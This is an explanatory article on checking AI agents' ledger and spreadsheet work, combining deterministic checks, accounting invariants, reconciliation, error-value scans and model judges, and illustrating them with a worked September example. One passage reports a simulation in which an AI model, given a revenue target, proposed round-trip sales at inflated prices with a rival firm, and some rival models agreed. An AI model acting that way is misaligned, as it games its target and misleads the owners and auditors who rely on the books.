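# Combining deterministic checks with judgement-based verifiers in AI agent pipelines

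## What are deterministic checks, judges and invariants?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a goal, calls tools such as a file editor or a database, reads the results, and continues until it decides that it has finished or its budget runs out. If someone gives an agent a month of bookkeeping, it returns a set of ledger entries, and that person has to decide whether to rely on them. Checking every entry by hand would defeat the purpose of using the agent, so developers often place it in an *agent pipeline*, a sequence of steps in which other components check the agent's work before anyone uses it.

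Those other components are of two kinds. A *deterministic check* is ordinary program code that always gives the same pass or fail for the same input. For example, it might add up two columns and reject the work if the totals differ. A *judge* assesses work that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether the description of an expense fits the invoice behind it. The judge is usually another language model, but it can be a person. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) makes the same distinction in its design for agents with built-in checking, but calls the deterministic check a "gate". The paper also points out that a judge can stop the work because the surrounding program enforces its verdict, and that this power doesn't show that the model is reliable.

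### A small firm's September

A hypothetical firm opens September with 10,000 in cash and no debts. During the month it receives 4,000 from a client, pays 600 in expenses (300 for hosting, 200 for software, 100 for travel) and buys a laptop for 1,500. An agent posts these events to the firm's ledger and builds a workbook that reports them.

The ledger is a collection of *accounts*, each of which tracks one kind of thing, such as cash, equipment, revenue or travel costs. In double-entry bookkeeping, the agent must record every event at least twice, as a *debit* to one account and a *credit* to another, for the same total. A debit increases assets (what the firm owns) and expenses (what it has used up), and decreases revenue, liabilities (debts to outsiders) and *equity* (what is left of the assets for the owners after subtracting the debts). A credit does the reverse, so a credit to cash means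 that cash went out.

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | Cash 4,000 | Revenue 4,000 |
| Firm pays its expenses | Hosting 300, software 200, travel 100 | Cash 600 |
| Firm buys the laptop | Equipment 1,500 | Cash 1,500 |

Each column comes to 6,100. At the end of the month the firm draws up a *balance sheet*, a list of what it owns on a given date and who has a claim on it. The firm owns 11,900 in cash and 1,500 in equipment, for a total of 13,400. It owes nothing, so all of this is equity, made up of the opening 10,000 and a profit of 3,400. The laptop has not reduced the profit because the firm has not yet started to depreciate it, which means charging its cost as an expense over the years of use.

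The workbook is a grid of cells. Each cell holds either a typed value or a formula, and a formula can contain a *cell reference*. According to Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel*, the reference A2 returns the value in cell A2. Suppose B2 holds the revenue and B3 to B5 hold the three expenses. Then =SUM(B3:B5) in B6 gives 600, and =B2-B6 in B7 gives the profit of 3,400. If the agent corrects the cost of the trip in B5 to 150, the program automatically updates B6 to 650 and B7 to 3,350. This *recalculation* is the main reason to use a spreadsheet, but it also carries an error in one cell into the cells that depend on it. When the program cannot compute a formula, it displays a *formula error* such as #DIV/0!, which marks a division by zero.

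### Invariants, misses and false alarms

An *invariant* is a property that every correct output must have. In bookkeeping, for example, total debits must equal total credits, and assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Books that don't balance are certainly wrong, but books that do may still contain other errors.

Suppose the agent debits the laptop's 1,500 to an expense account instead of to equipment. The firm now appears to own 11,900 in cash and nothing else, profit drops to 1,900, and equity drops to 11,900. Assets still equal equity, and debits still equal credits at 6,100 each, so code that tests either property accepts these books every time it runs. Determinism makes a check repeatable, which is useful, but it doesn't make the check correct, because the code passes any error that doesn't break its rule. A wrong output that a check accepts is called a *miss*.

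Afoud and Wu trace a miss of this sort through a chain of steps. Their agent had to work out on which continent Ignacio Esparza was born, find the Italian who had sailed along its east coast for England, and name that navigator's son (Sebastian Cabot). The agent correctly placed the birth in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then picked the wrong navigator, went from there to James Cook, and never reached an answer. Whenever a step returned something, code checked that the result was not empty, was the right type of thing, contained no tool errors, and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. Every result passed. The mistake was in how the steps fitted together, which no check in the pipeline tested. The second step had returned a person, but the third needed a region, so code that compared the two types would have stopped the chain without calling a model. When deterministic checks miss an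 error, then, the job may need a rule that nobody has written yet rather than a judge.

The opposite error is a *false alarm*, in which a check rejects a correct output. A correctly coded check of a true invariant cannot cause one, because every correct output satisfies the invariant by definition. False alarms come from coding mistakes and from rules that hold only most of the time. Suppose the firm sends the 100 for travel on 30 September and the bank processes it on 1 October. The books correctly show 11,900 in cash, but the September bank statement shows 12,000, so a check that the two are equal rejects correct work. Accountants handle such cases by *reconciliation*, which means comparing the books with an independent record and explaining every difference.

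Researchers often measure a check by adding known errors (*seeded errors*) to correct work and counting how many the check catches. A check's *recall* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, so a check that rejects 15 of 20 wrong ledgers has a recall of 75%. Recall means little without the number of false alarms, because a check that rejected everything would have a recall of 100%.

Judges miss errors and raise false alarms too. A judge may also give different answers to the same question, though this difference from code is smaller than it sounds. When Afoud and Wu turned off random sampling, the language model in two of their set-ups repeated its first run exactly. They attribute this to the setting and do not count it as evidence of stability. The more lasting advantage of code is probably that someone can read the rule and, after a miss, see which property it left out.

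A judge can also fail to answer because a server is overloaded or a call times out. Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* adds a third result, error, to pass and fail for this case. The program retries the call and records an error if it runs out of attempts, so that a broken connection does not count as a fail.

### From arithmetic to judgement

Properties of the September books differ in what a checker needs to test them. Code needs only the ledger to check that debits equal credits. It can also check whether the profit in the workbook matches the revenue and expenses in the ledger without outside information, since the agent produced both.

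Checking that the cash account agrees with the bank statement is just as mechanical, provided that someone supplies the statement. So is checking that an invoice exists for the 300 of hosting and shows that amount. The invoice check is a *provenance check*, which tests whether each entry or figure points to a source document that exists and matches it. Both comparisons are trivial, but the pipeline needs a trustworthy copy of the outside record. If the bank statement is wrong or incomplete, the check can pass an incorrect account or fail a correct one.

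Whether to record the laptop as an asset or an expense depends on what kind of item it is, how long the firm expects to use it and which accounting rules the firm follows. Checking the arithmetic cannot settle the question, because the entries balance either way. It requires a judge, and sometimes that judge needs to be an accountant.

A property's place on this scale can shift. The firm might adopt a policy that anything costing over 1,000 and lasting more than a year counts as equipment. Code can then compare 1,500 with 1,000. A person still had to choose the threshold, and something still has to establish that laptops last more than a year, but the judge has a much narrower question to answer. Afoud and Wu report a similar, smaller shift. All seven of their deterministic checks on answers accepted an answer that was just a placeholder, three dots instead of a name, and one of their judges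 then caught it. Once they had seen the error, three lines of code were enough to catch it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system with a similar division, which helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. Code compares dates, identifiers and numbers in the draft with the source material. For free text, which can't be compared exactly, a neural network scores how close each statement is in meaning to the source. The system detected over 83% of the invented structured items and 72% of the invented statements in free text. Even comparing dates requires a decision about what counts as the same, since the system has to accept 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as one day.

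### Where the ideas come from

Merchants ran deterministic checks by hand centuries before computers existed. Luca Pacioli's *Summa de arithmetica* of 1494 contains the first printed explanation of double-entry bookkeeping, though the National Library of Scotland notes that he claimed only to be recording current practice in Venice. Pacioli tells the merchant to begin by having a helper call out each journal entry while the merchant finds it in the ledger and ticks it off. In a faster second check, the merchant adds up all the debits on the left of a sheet and all the credits on the right. If the totals differ, the ledger contains a mistake that the merchant must find.

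The same idea survived in data processing as the *control total*. A clerk gathers source documents into a batch, counts them and adds up one field, and after data entry the computer repeats the count and the sum. The five documents from the September example would give a count of 5 and a total of 6,100. An agent that skipped the travel receipt would get 4 and 6,000, although its debits and credits would still agree. Under the federal audit guidance in the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003), a batch whose figures disagree goes no further until someone has investigated. The clerk may have made a mistake in the control total itself, in which case the disagreement is a false alarm. The total can also be a number with no meaning of its own, such as a sum of account numbers, which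 IBM's user manual for its 1130 computer calls a "hash" total. It still works as a check because it will normally change if a punched card goes missing.

Programmers reached a similar idea in a different way, and the first example was also a sum. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces a talk that Alan Turing gave at Cambridge in June 1949 on how to check a large program. Turing's example was adding 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 to get 26104. Because of the carries, a checker has to go through the whole sum at one sitting. If whoever did the sum also writes down the column totals (34, 17, 29 and 23, from right to left), the checker can check each column separately and finish with one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to give the same help by writing *assertions*, statements of what must be true when the machine reaches a given point. Robert Floyd in 1967 and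 Tony Hoare in 1969 turned this into a general method for reasoning about programs.

Hoare extended it to stored data in 1972. *Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) explains the result with a bank account, where the balance must equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. Each operation can rely on that property when it starts and must make sure it holds when it ends, but may break it in between. The same applies to a ledger. After the agent debits 1,500 to equipment and before it credits cash, the books do not balance, so a check that runs at that moment raises a false alarm.

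The full scheme, design by contract, treats each call from one piece of software to another as an agreement with obligations on both sides. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares this to hiring a courier in Paris, where the customer hands over a parcel of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition, and the routine it calls must then satisfy the postcondition. A broken assertion always signals a bug, which is in the caller if the precondition failed and in the routine if the postcondition failed.

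Agents differ from contract-based programs at this last step. *ET*, a tutorial for the contract-based programming language Eiffel, says developers can switch off most assertion monitoring when they release a program, because the assertions always hold in a program without bugs. It also reserves contracts for communication between pieces of software and leaves bad user input to ordinary tests. An agent's output is more like user input than the output of a finished routine, because it can vary from one run to the next, and a hundred balanced ledgers do not guarantee that the next one will balance. The pipeline therefore has to check every new output for as long as the agent is in use.

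## Which errors in a ledger can code detect?

Most checks on a ledger compare two figures that ought to agree. Such a check catches an error only if the error changes one figure without changing the other by the same amount. If the agent in the September example leaves out the hosting bill, the cash in the books is wrong but the bank's figure is still right, so comparing the two exposes the mistake. Recording the laptop as an expense affects neither figure, so the same comparison misses that error.

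The usual checks fall into three levels. The lowest compares debits with credits, the middle compares different parts of the books, and the highest compares the books with records the agent did not write.

### Sums that must come to zero

It helps to write debits as positive numbers and credits as negative ones. Beancount, an accounting program that keeps the ledger in a text file, does this. Each entry there consists of a date, a description and two or more *postings*, which are lines naming an account and an amount. The lowest rung of the ladder is then:

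*sum of the postings in each entry = 0*

The laptop entry passes because +1,500 for equipment and −1,500 for cash cancel. The rule catches entries with only one side, with two debits and no credit, or with unequal sides. It misses any error that keeps the sides equal. Accounting software usually refuses to save an entry that breaks the rule, according to *Suspense accounts and error correction*, a study guide from ACCA, a professional body for accountants.

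The next rung is the *trial balance*, a list of every account with its balance on a given date:

*sum of all account balances = 0*

In the correct September books, cash of 11,900, equipment of 1,500 and expenses of 600 make 14,000 of debits. The opening equity of 10,000 and revenue of 4,000 make 14,000 of credits. The third rung, the accounting equation, sorts the same balances by type. Until someone transfers the month's profit into equity, its full form is:

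*assets = liabilities + equity + revenue − expenses*

For September this gives 13,400 = 0 + 10,000 + 4,000 − 600.

Once the software forces every entry to balance, these three rules are nearly the same test. An account's balance is its opening balance plus its postings, so adding up all the accounts means adding up the opening balances and every posting in the ledger, grouped by account instead of by entry. If the opening balances sum to zero and every entry sums to zero, the total must be zero too. Moving the credit balances to the other side of the equals sign turns that total into the accounting equation. According to the Beancount manual, the zero-sum rule "engenders the accounting equation". The open-source project *Pacioli* has written the result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs. A pipeline that runs all three rules on balanced entries therefore gets little more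 assurance than from running one.

They are only nearly the same because a report can be wrong even when the entries are right. hledger's *Balancing the accounting equation* explains, for a similar program, that a report starting partway through the books must include the earlier balances and leave out any postings the user has exempted from balancing. LedgerLoom, another accounting project, warns about reports that mix sign conventions. The equation helps find faults like these, but they are in the reporting code, not the agent's entries. The trial balance can also miss errors that the rule for single entries would catch. If one entry has 270 too much on the debit side and another has 270 too much on the credit side, the totals still agree.

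### Errors that a trial balance cannot reveal

ACCA describes five errors that leave debits equal to credits. *Study tips* (Myers, 2020), an article for trainee bookkeepers, adds a sixth, the compensating error, in which two mistakes cancel out. The exam board AQA lists the same six in *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, part of its accounting syllabus.

| Error | How it could happen in September | What could expose it |
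|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent never enters the hosting bill | The bank statement, or an invoice with no entry |
| Wrong account of the same type ("commission") | It charges the 200 for software to hosting | A person or model that reads the invoice |
| Wrong type of account ("principle") | It records the laptop as an expense | A separate list of equipment, or a judge |
| Wrong original amount | It reads the 100 for travel as 1,000 and uses that on both sides | The bank statement or the receipt |
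| Reversed entry | It credits hosting and debits cash | The bank statement |
| Compensating errors | It records hosting 50 too high and software 50 too low | The amounts on the two invoices |

A reversed entry produces a difference of twice its amount. In ACCA's worked example, a bookkeeper enters $8,980 of returned goods as a sale, which overstates what customers owe by $17,960. Code that finds an unexplained difference can therefore search for an entry of half that amount.

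When Michelle doesn't know where an amount belongs, she posts it to a *suspense account*, a temporary holding place, so the entry still balances. Four of her six errors went through this account and left a credit balance of $1,010. A rule that the suspense account must be empty at the end of the period would have flagged them. But that balance is $1,230 in credits minus $220 in debits, and other errors could have cancelled completely, so it is safer for the code to look for individual uncleared items. The returned goods and $115 of forgotten bank charges didn't go through the suspense account, so they need other checks.

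### Comparing one part of the books with another

For every account, the balance at the end of a period has to follow from the balance at the start:

*closing balance = opening balance + movements*

September's cash balance passes, since 10,000 + 4,000 − 600 − 1,500 = 11,900. This check catches a balance that someone typed over and entries that went missing between two systems. If the code also compares September's opening balance with August's closing balance, it catches changes to a month that the firm had already closed. The check misses any mistake within the movements. It can't fail if the program computed the closing balance from those movements, so it is mainly useful for figures from elsewhere, such as a balance that the agent copied into a workbook.

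A firm with many customers usually keeps a *subledger*, with a separate record for each customer, and a *control account* in the main ledger that holds the total:

*control account = sum of the balances in its subledger*

If one client owes 700 and another owes 300, the control account must show 1,000. Comparing the client balances with the control account catches an invoice that reached only one of the two records. It misses an invoice charged to the wrong client, which leaves the total unchanged, and an invoice missing from both records. Here too the records must come from separate sources, because if the software writes both from a single entry, they will agree even if the entry is wrong.

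The agent's finished statements need a check of their own, because an agent can write good entries and then add them up badly. Code can *replay* the entries by starting from the opening balances, applying each entry in turn and drawing up its own statements:

*opening balances + all entries = reported statements*

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay of this kind to score language models on accounting tasks. The replay catches wrong totals, missing lines and amounts under the wrong heading, but it misses errors in the entries because it copies them into its own version.

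A language model can make the same comparison, but less precisely. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on financial statements from large American companies, with errors added and a list of transactions to check the statements against. GPT-4, a model from 2023, recognised every statement with a single error as wrong, but identified the faulty row only 74% of the time. Code can find the row by subtraction if it has the complete entries and their accounts.

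### Comparing the books with outside records

The bank statement is often the most useful outside record, because the agent has no part in writing it. The rule has to allow for money in transit:

*cash in the books = bank balance + deposits still to arrive − payments still to leave*

With the 100 for travel still in transit, as in the earlier example, the September books pass with 11,900 = 12,000 + 0 − 100. The check catches omissions, duplicates, reversed entries and wrong amounts if they affect cash. It misses errors in recording unpaid bills or depreciation, which don't. Two cash errors can also cancel out, so it is better to match the individual lines of the statement than to compare only the final balance.

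In Beancount, the user can write the bank's balance into the ledger as a *balance assertion*, and the program reports an error if the entries add up to a different amount. The manual recommends this for catching transactions entered twice, which easily happens when a transfer appears in two banks' files. The program tests the balance at the start of the day, so the closing balance for 30 September belongs under 1 October. An agent that dates it 30 September will get a false alarm if the balance changed that day.

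An assertion also doesn't check entries that come after it. hledger has an optional check that requires an account's latest assertion to fall within the seven days before its latest posting. Beancount's "pad" command, by contrast, inserts whatever amount the next assertion needs to pass. This is useful for setting up opening balances, but elsewhere it can create a plug entry, with no real transaction behind it.

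The Beancount manual says that balance assertions make sense only for assets and liabilities, because what matters for income and expenses is the change over a period. A firm can also check its cash balance against a bank statement, but it receives no similar statement of what its total travel costs should be. This is a large part of why bank checks are good at finding missing payments but poor at finding payments recorded in the wrong expense account.

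Invoices and receipts fill some of that gap:

*for every entry, there is a document with the same amount, date and other party*

This provenance check catches invented payments and misread amounts. To catch omissions, the code must also check that each document has an entry in the ledger. This works even for unpaid bills, as long as they are in the folder.

The check has to examine the documents' contents. hledger comes with an example script that tests whether linked files exist, but an agent can link an entry to a real but unrelated file. Tumpati and colleagues found in one test that 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Even a check that examines the contents can pass an entry in the wrong account, since the laptop's invoice shows 1,500 whichever account the agent chooses.

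The last rung guards against recording the same thing twice:

*each document supports at most one entry for each event*

A check for duplicates needs to allow one entry per invoice for each event. An example in the Beancount manual links one invoice for $8,450 to two correct entries, one for sending the bill and another for receiving the money. A check that allowed each invoice only once would reject the second. Payment in instalments needs a further exception, which allows several payments as long as they total no more than the invoice amount. Comparing suppliers and invoice numbers works better than comparing file names, because the same invoice can arrive as an email attachment and again as a scan.

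### Three errors in the September books

Suppose the agent posts each September bill as a separate entry and the bank has processed everything by the end of the month. If the agent debits hosting 300 but credits cash only 30, the entry sums to +270 and the software rejects it immediately. If the software had let it through, the trial balance would have shown debits of 14,270 against credits of 14,000.

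The other two errors pass the earlier checks. The agent leaves out the hosting bill in one and records the laptop as an expense in the other.

| Check | Hosting left out | Laptop as an expense |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry sums to zero | Pass | Pass |
| Trial balance | Pass: 14,000 on each side | Pass: 14,000 on each side |
| Assets = liabilities + equity | Pass: both 13,700 | Pass: both 11,900 |
| Opening cash + movements | Pass: 12,200 | Pass: 11,900 |
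| Equipment account = equipment list | Pass | Fail, if the firm keeps a separate list |
| Replay gives the reported statements | Pass | Pass |
| Cash = bank statement (11,900) | Fail: 12,200 in the books | Pass |
| Entries and documents match | Fail: an invoice has no entry | Pass |
| No document posted twice | Pass | Pass |

Both wrong ledgers have the same trial balance total as the correct one. Code can detect the missing hosting bill by comparing the ledger with any outside record. The laptop error, which cuts the profit to 1,900, passes both the balance check and the bank check. Only an equipment list compiled independently of the ledger could expose it, because a list the agent produces from its own entries would also omit the laptop.

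Errors like the one with the laptop happen in real firms. ICAEW's *How to use Copilot to detect balance sheet errors* (2026) describes how Joe Burns, who runs an IT company, found negative numbers in odd places on its balance sheet. The firm had recorded income in advance (money received for work it had not yet done, which is a liability) as accrued income (work done but not yet billed, which is an asset). An agent that Burns built with Microsoft's Copilot found the mistake, and the firm's accountants confirmed it.

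A check that flagged assets with negative balances would probably have found the symptom. It would have to be a warning rather than an invariant, because some negative balances are correct. The Beancount manual gives the example of an overdrawn bank account.

Accurate entries can still give a false picture of a business. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run competing firms in a simulated coffee trade and gave two of them a revenue target. One model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed that the two rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record revenue, and some of the models running the rival firm accepted. In such a scheme the goods move, the invoices are real and the books balance. Code can look for this pattern if someone thinks of it in advance. For instance, the simulation ignores sales between firms that also traded in the opposite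 direction when it calculates market prices.

### Tests on entries written by models

In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well Beancount's own checks catch errors when a model writes the entries. They gave five models the balance sheets of five large companies, including Airbus and SAP. The models had to invent business events that would raise or lower a measure of the company's ability to pay its short-term debts, such as current assets divided by current liabilities, and write each event as a Beancount entry. The researchers added the entries to the company's ledger and ran Beancount's compiler, which reads the file and reports errors. An expert then reviewed a sample of 300 of the 1,500 results.

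| Result | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|
| No entry written | 40% |
| Entry uses an account that does not exist | 17.67% |
| Entry does not balance | 23.33% |
| Entry compiles but is wrong | 10.67% |
| Entry compiles and is right | 8.33% |

Two models specialised in programming account for all the missing entries. The other three wrote 180 entries, of which 155 were wrong. The compiler rejected 123 of the wrong entries, a recall of 79%. It accepted the remaining 57 entries, and 32 of those were wrong. Even with that recall, most of the accepted entries were wrong because the models wrote so few correct ones. A firm therefore can't judge from recall alone how far to trust the entries that pass.

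One of the accepted errors came from Llama 3, which described a company receiving 700 euros from the "sale" of its long-term debts. The entry increased both cash and debt by 700, so it balanced, and it would have been correct for a new loan. But a company can't raise money by selling what it owes, and the compiler missed this error because it does not read the description. When the researchers also checked whether the invented events made sense, only 7 of the 300 combinations of event and entry were entirely correct.

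Figueroa and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-4o, as a judge on ten of the nonsensical events, and it failed to recognise the problem in any of them. The sample was very small and included no sensible events, so the test does not show how often the model raises false alarms. The result does suggest that a firm should test a judge on known errors before relying on it for the cases that code misses.

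These percentages are weak evidence about current agents because all the models are old. The five that wrote the entries date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then, with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o is from 2024.

Modern Treasury's *How Well Do LLMs Know Double-Entry Accounting?* tested newer models, from late 2025, and three smaller open ones. Each model had to design the accounts and write the entries for simple and complex versions of a digital wallet and a payroll service, and an engineer graded the results by hand. Of the 21 attempts that finished, nine contained wrong entries. The simplest check, whether the entries balance, would have caught five of those nine and missed the other four.

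Gemini 3 made no mistakes. GPT-5.2 produced unbalanced entries for the simple payroll. Claude Opus 4.5 balanced its entries for the complex payroll, but it treated money from employers as an amount the employers owed, although it had set up that account as a liability. There were too few attempts to rank the models, but both kinds of error were still occurring.

Thrift's *Can your agent balance these books?*, published in September 2026 on a website that offers Beancount tools, describes a small test with a more recent agent. The books opened with $1,000, and a bank file contained a client payment of $2,000, a hosting bill of $29 and a café bill of $12.50. Before running any report, Thrift calculated from these figures that the account should end at $2,958.50, with a profit of $1,958.50.

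The test checked the accounting software and the agent separately. A script first ran the software in a fresh folder and confirmed that a preview changed nothing, that importing the bank file a second time produced three duplicate warnings and no new entries, and that the program refused an entry of −5 against +4 and left the ledger unchanged. The agent then worked on its own copy of the books without human help or a list of categories. When the software could not write to a folder outside the agent's workspace, the agent found a setting that moved the file. The agent finished after 22 tool calls, and when Thrift queried its ledger afterwards, both totals matched the expected figures.

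This single run on three unambiguous transactions demonstrates the method but doesn't measure the agent's reliability. The method's strength is that the expected totals came from the bank file, not from the agent's own report. But as Thrift points out, a passing check never proves that dining was the right account for the café. If the agent had booked the café under software and the hosting under dining, both totals would have been the same.

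## Which errors in a spreadsheet can code detect?

The workbook may be wrong even when the ledger it reports is correct, because the agent has to write formulas to total the entries. Some faulty formulas leave an error value in the cell, while others return an ordinary number that is wrong.

Suppose the agent lists the September expenses on a separate sheet, with 300 for hosting in B2, 200 for software in B3 and 100 for travel in B4. In B5 it writes =SUM(B2:B3), which stops one row short. The total is 500 instead of 600, so profit is 3,500 instead of 3,400, and neither cell displays an error.

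### Error values

Microsoft lists seven common error values in Excel. In *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014) counted occurrences of most of these values across 9,120 workbooks from Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during a legal investigation.

| Error value | Usual cause | Example | Enron workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| #REF! | The formula refers to a cell that no longer exists | Someone deletes the row for travel | 931 |
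| #N/A | A lookup finds no match | The supplier is not on the list | 635 |
| #DIV/0! | Division by zero or by an empty cell | Revenue per client, with no clients entered | 580 |
| #VALUE! | The wrong type of data | Adding 300 to the text "200 euros" | 423 |
| #NAME? | Excel does not recognise a name | =SUMM(B2:B4) | 297 |
| #NUM! | A number the operation cannot use | The square root of −1 | 52 |
| #NULL! | A space where the formula needs a comma or colon | =SUM(B2 B4) | No count |

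Some workbooks contained several kinds of error. In all, 2,205 of them (24%) had at least one.

Code can find these errors by comparing every cell's value with the list. False alarms are rare, though some workbooks contain #N/A on purpose, to show that a lookup correctly found nothing. One mistake can produce many error values, because a formula that uses a faulty cell normally returns the error too. In the Enron workbooks, an average of 9.6 other formulas depended on each faulty one. The scan should read the cell values and not rely on Excel's warning triangles, because Excel doesn't mark error values typed directly into a cell.

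The same mistake can produce an error value in one formula but not in another. If B3 contains the text "200 euros", =B2+B3+B4 returns #VALUE!, but =SUM(B2:B4) skips the text and returns the total of B2 and B4, so a scan for error values misses the mistake.

### Why the scan must follow a recalculation

An Excel file can store each formula together with its last computed result. Agents often write workbooks with a code library that can't compute formulas, so the stored result may be missing or wrong until a spreadsheet program opens the file:

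- Anthropic's *XLSX*, a set of instructions for agents that work on spreadsheets, warns that the Python library openpyxl stores no result at all. Other code that reads the file finds nothing in those cells.
- XlsxWriter's *Working with Formulas* explains that this library stores 0 as the result of every formula and marks the file for recalculation when someone opens it.
- openxlsx2's *Add formulas to a workbook* warns that a result already in the file can't be trusted until spreadsheet software evaluates the formula. If an agent changes travel from 100 to 150 with a library like this, the stored total can remain at 600.

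A scan for error values does not catch empty cells, zeros or outdated numbers. Without a recalculation, it can therefore pass a workbook in which no formula has ever run. ICAEW advises treating Excel's calculation mode indicator as useful information, not as proof that every value is up to date.

### Anthropic's spreadsheet skill

Anthropic publishes its spreadsheet instructions as a *skill*, a folder of text and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. skills.sh's *xlsx* (2026), the skill's page in a skills directory, lists about 213,000 installations. The skill requires every workbook to have zero formula errors. It also instructs the agent to enter formulas instead of results computed elsewhere, so that the sheet updates when its inputs change.

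Whenever a workbook contains formulas, the agent must run a script called recalc.py. The script has LibreOffice, a free office suite, compute every formula and save the results in the file. It then returns a short report with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| status | "success" or "errors_found" |
| total_formulas | The number of formulas |
| total_errors | The number of errors |
| error_summary | Up to 100 cell addresses for each kind of error |
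| locations_truncated | The number of addresses left out of the list |
| error | Appears instead of "status" if the script recalculated nothing |

The agent repairs the listed cells and reruns the script. If an error seems to have been there before the agent started, the agent must check that cell in the original file.

When the script ends, it also returns an *exit code*, a number that by convention is 0 for success. Many pipelines continue whenever they receive 0. But recalc.py returns 0 even when it finds errors, because the recalculation worked. It returns another number only if it recalculated nothing. A pipeline therefore has to read the status or the error count, because one that reads only the exit code will accept a workbook full of #REF! errors.

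Other scripts use different conventions. One from Nous Research, which develops the Hermes agent, returns 0 even when LibreOffice is missing and the spreadsheet hasn't been recalculated, though its printed report shows the failure.

The number of formulas is also worth checking, because a workbook in which the agent typed every result as a value has no formula errors.

Anthropic writes of the script that "a green recalc proves your formulas evaluate, not that they are right." In the skill, it also tells the agent to write two or three formulas and check their values before filling a whole grid. This might catch =SUM(B2:B3) if the agent works out the expected total separately.

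Differences between LibreOffice and Excel also cause problems. The skill's version of LibreOffice can't compute some newer Excel functions, such as XLOOKUP, and writes #NAME? into the file. Newer versions can compute them, but a function that should fill several cells, such as FILTER, may fill only the first. The script still reports zero errors when this happens. If a workbook links to missing files and openpyxl has removed its stored values, recalculating it in LibreOffice replaces the formulas with #NAME? and deletes the links. The script won't run then unless the agent overrides it.

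Finding an error value is much easier than repairing it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) asked models to repair 100 workbooks in which financial experts had put errors of ten kinds, without telling the models what or where the errors were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, fully repaired 12 of the workbooks. Error values such as #REF! were among the hardest to repair. GPT-5.2 did best on them but restored only 22% of the affected cells. One likely reason is that #REF! replaces the original cell address, so the model has to work out what the formula used to refer to. Stronger models released since then may do better.

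### How many errors show an error value?

Far more workbooks contain errors than show error values. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) collected inspections of 85 working spreadsheets. Commercial auditors did most of the inspections, which took several days each. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets, while 24% of the Enron workbooks showed an error value. The samples differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that most faulty workbooks would pass a scan for error values. Hermans and Murphy-Hill could not count wrong formulas that return ordinary numbers, because they didn't know what the workbooks' creators had intended.

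Panko also reports 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Even a low rate matters when a result depends on many cells. If each cell has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error among *n* cells is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each cell independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong cell. Real errors are not independent. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises an audit of 50 workbooks in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average, probably because people copy formulas.

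In one experiment Panko describes, 45% of the errors were mistakes in logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as pointing to the wrong cell. A formula with any of these errors usually still returns a value. People don't reliably find them by reading, either. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, reviewers found 60% of the errors on average.

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested 20 language models on a simple sheet with 12 seeded errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and Copilot found four. Many models caught wrong references but missed obvious numerical anomalies, which code could have flagged. The test used only one small sheet, so it gives little evidence of how the models would do on a large workbook.

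*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents from 1995 to 2026. Formula and logic errors caused 35 of them, data entry 19, and mistakes in moving or rearranging data 17. The incidents show that expensive errors can look like ordinary data. In 1995 someone at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because of a wrong date. The collection can't show how often errors occur, since most of its cases are serious ones that reached the press.

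### Formulas that differ from their neighbours

Neighbouring formulas usually do the same calculation on different cells. If the expense sheet had a column for each month, B5 should contain =SUM(B2:B4) and C5 should contain =SUM(C2:C4). Excel can flag a formula that breaks this pattern, and Microsoft's *Fix an inconsistent formula* explains how to ignore the warning when the difference is deliberate.

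*ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) describes a more general method. The program adds up the distances from a formula to the cells it references, counting rows above as negative, to form a "fingerprint". In B5, =SUM(B2:B4) refers to cells three, two and one rows up, so its fingerprint is −6. The formula =SUM(C2:C4) in C5 has the same fingerprint. If B5 contained the faulty formula =SUM(B2:B3) instead, its fingerprint would be −5, which doesn't match the one in C5.

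The program then measures how mixed the fingerprints in an area are, using normalised entropy:

*η = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of cells in group *i*, and *n* is the number of cells. In a row of twelve monthly totals where only the last formula differs, the shares are 11/12 and 1/12, which gives about 0.12. If the last formula matched the others, the result would be 0. ExceLint flags cells where a change would simplify the layout in this way. It prioritizes small differences because large ones usually mean the author wanted a different calculation.

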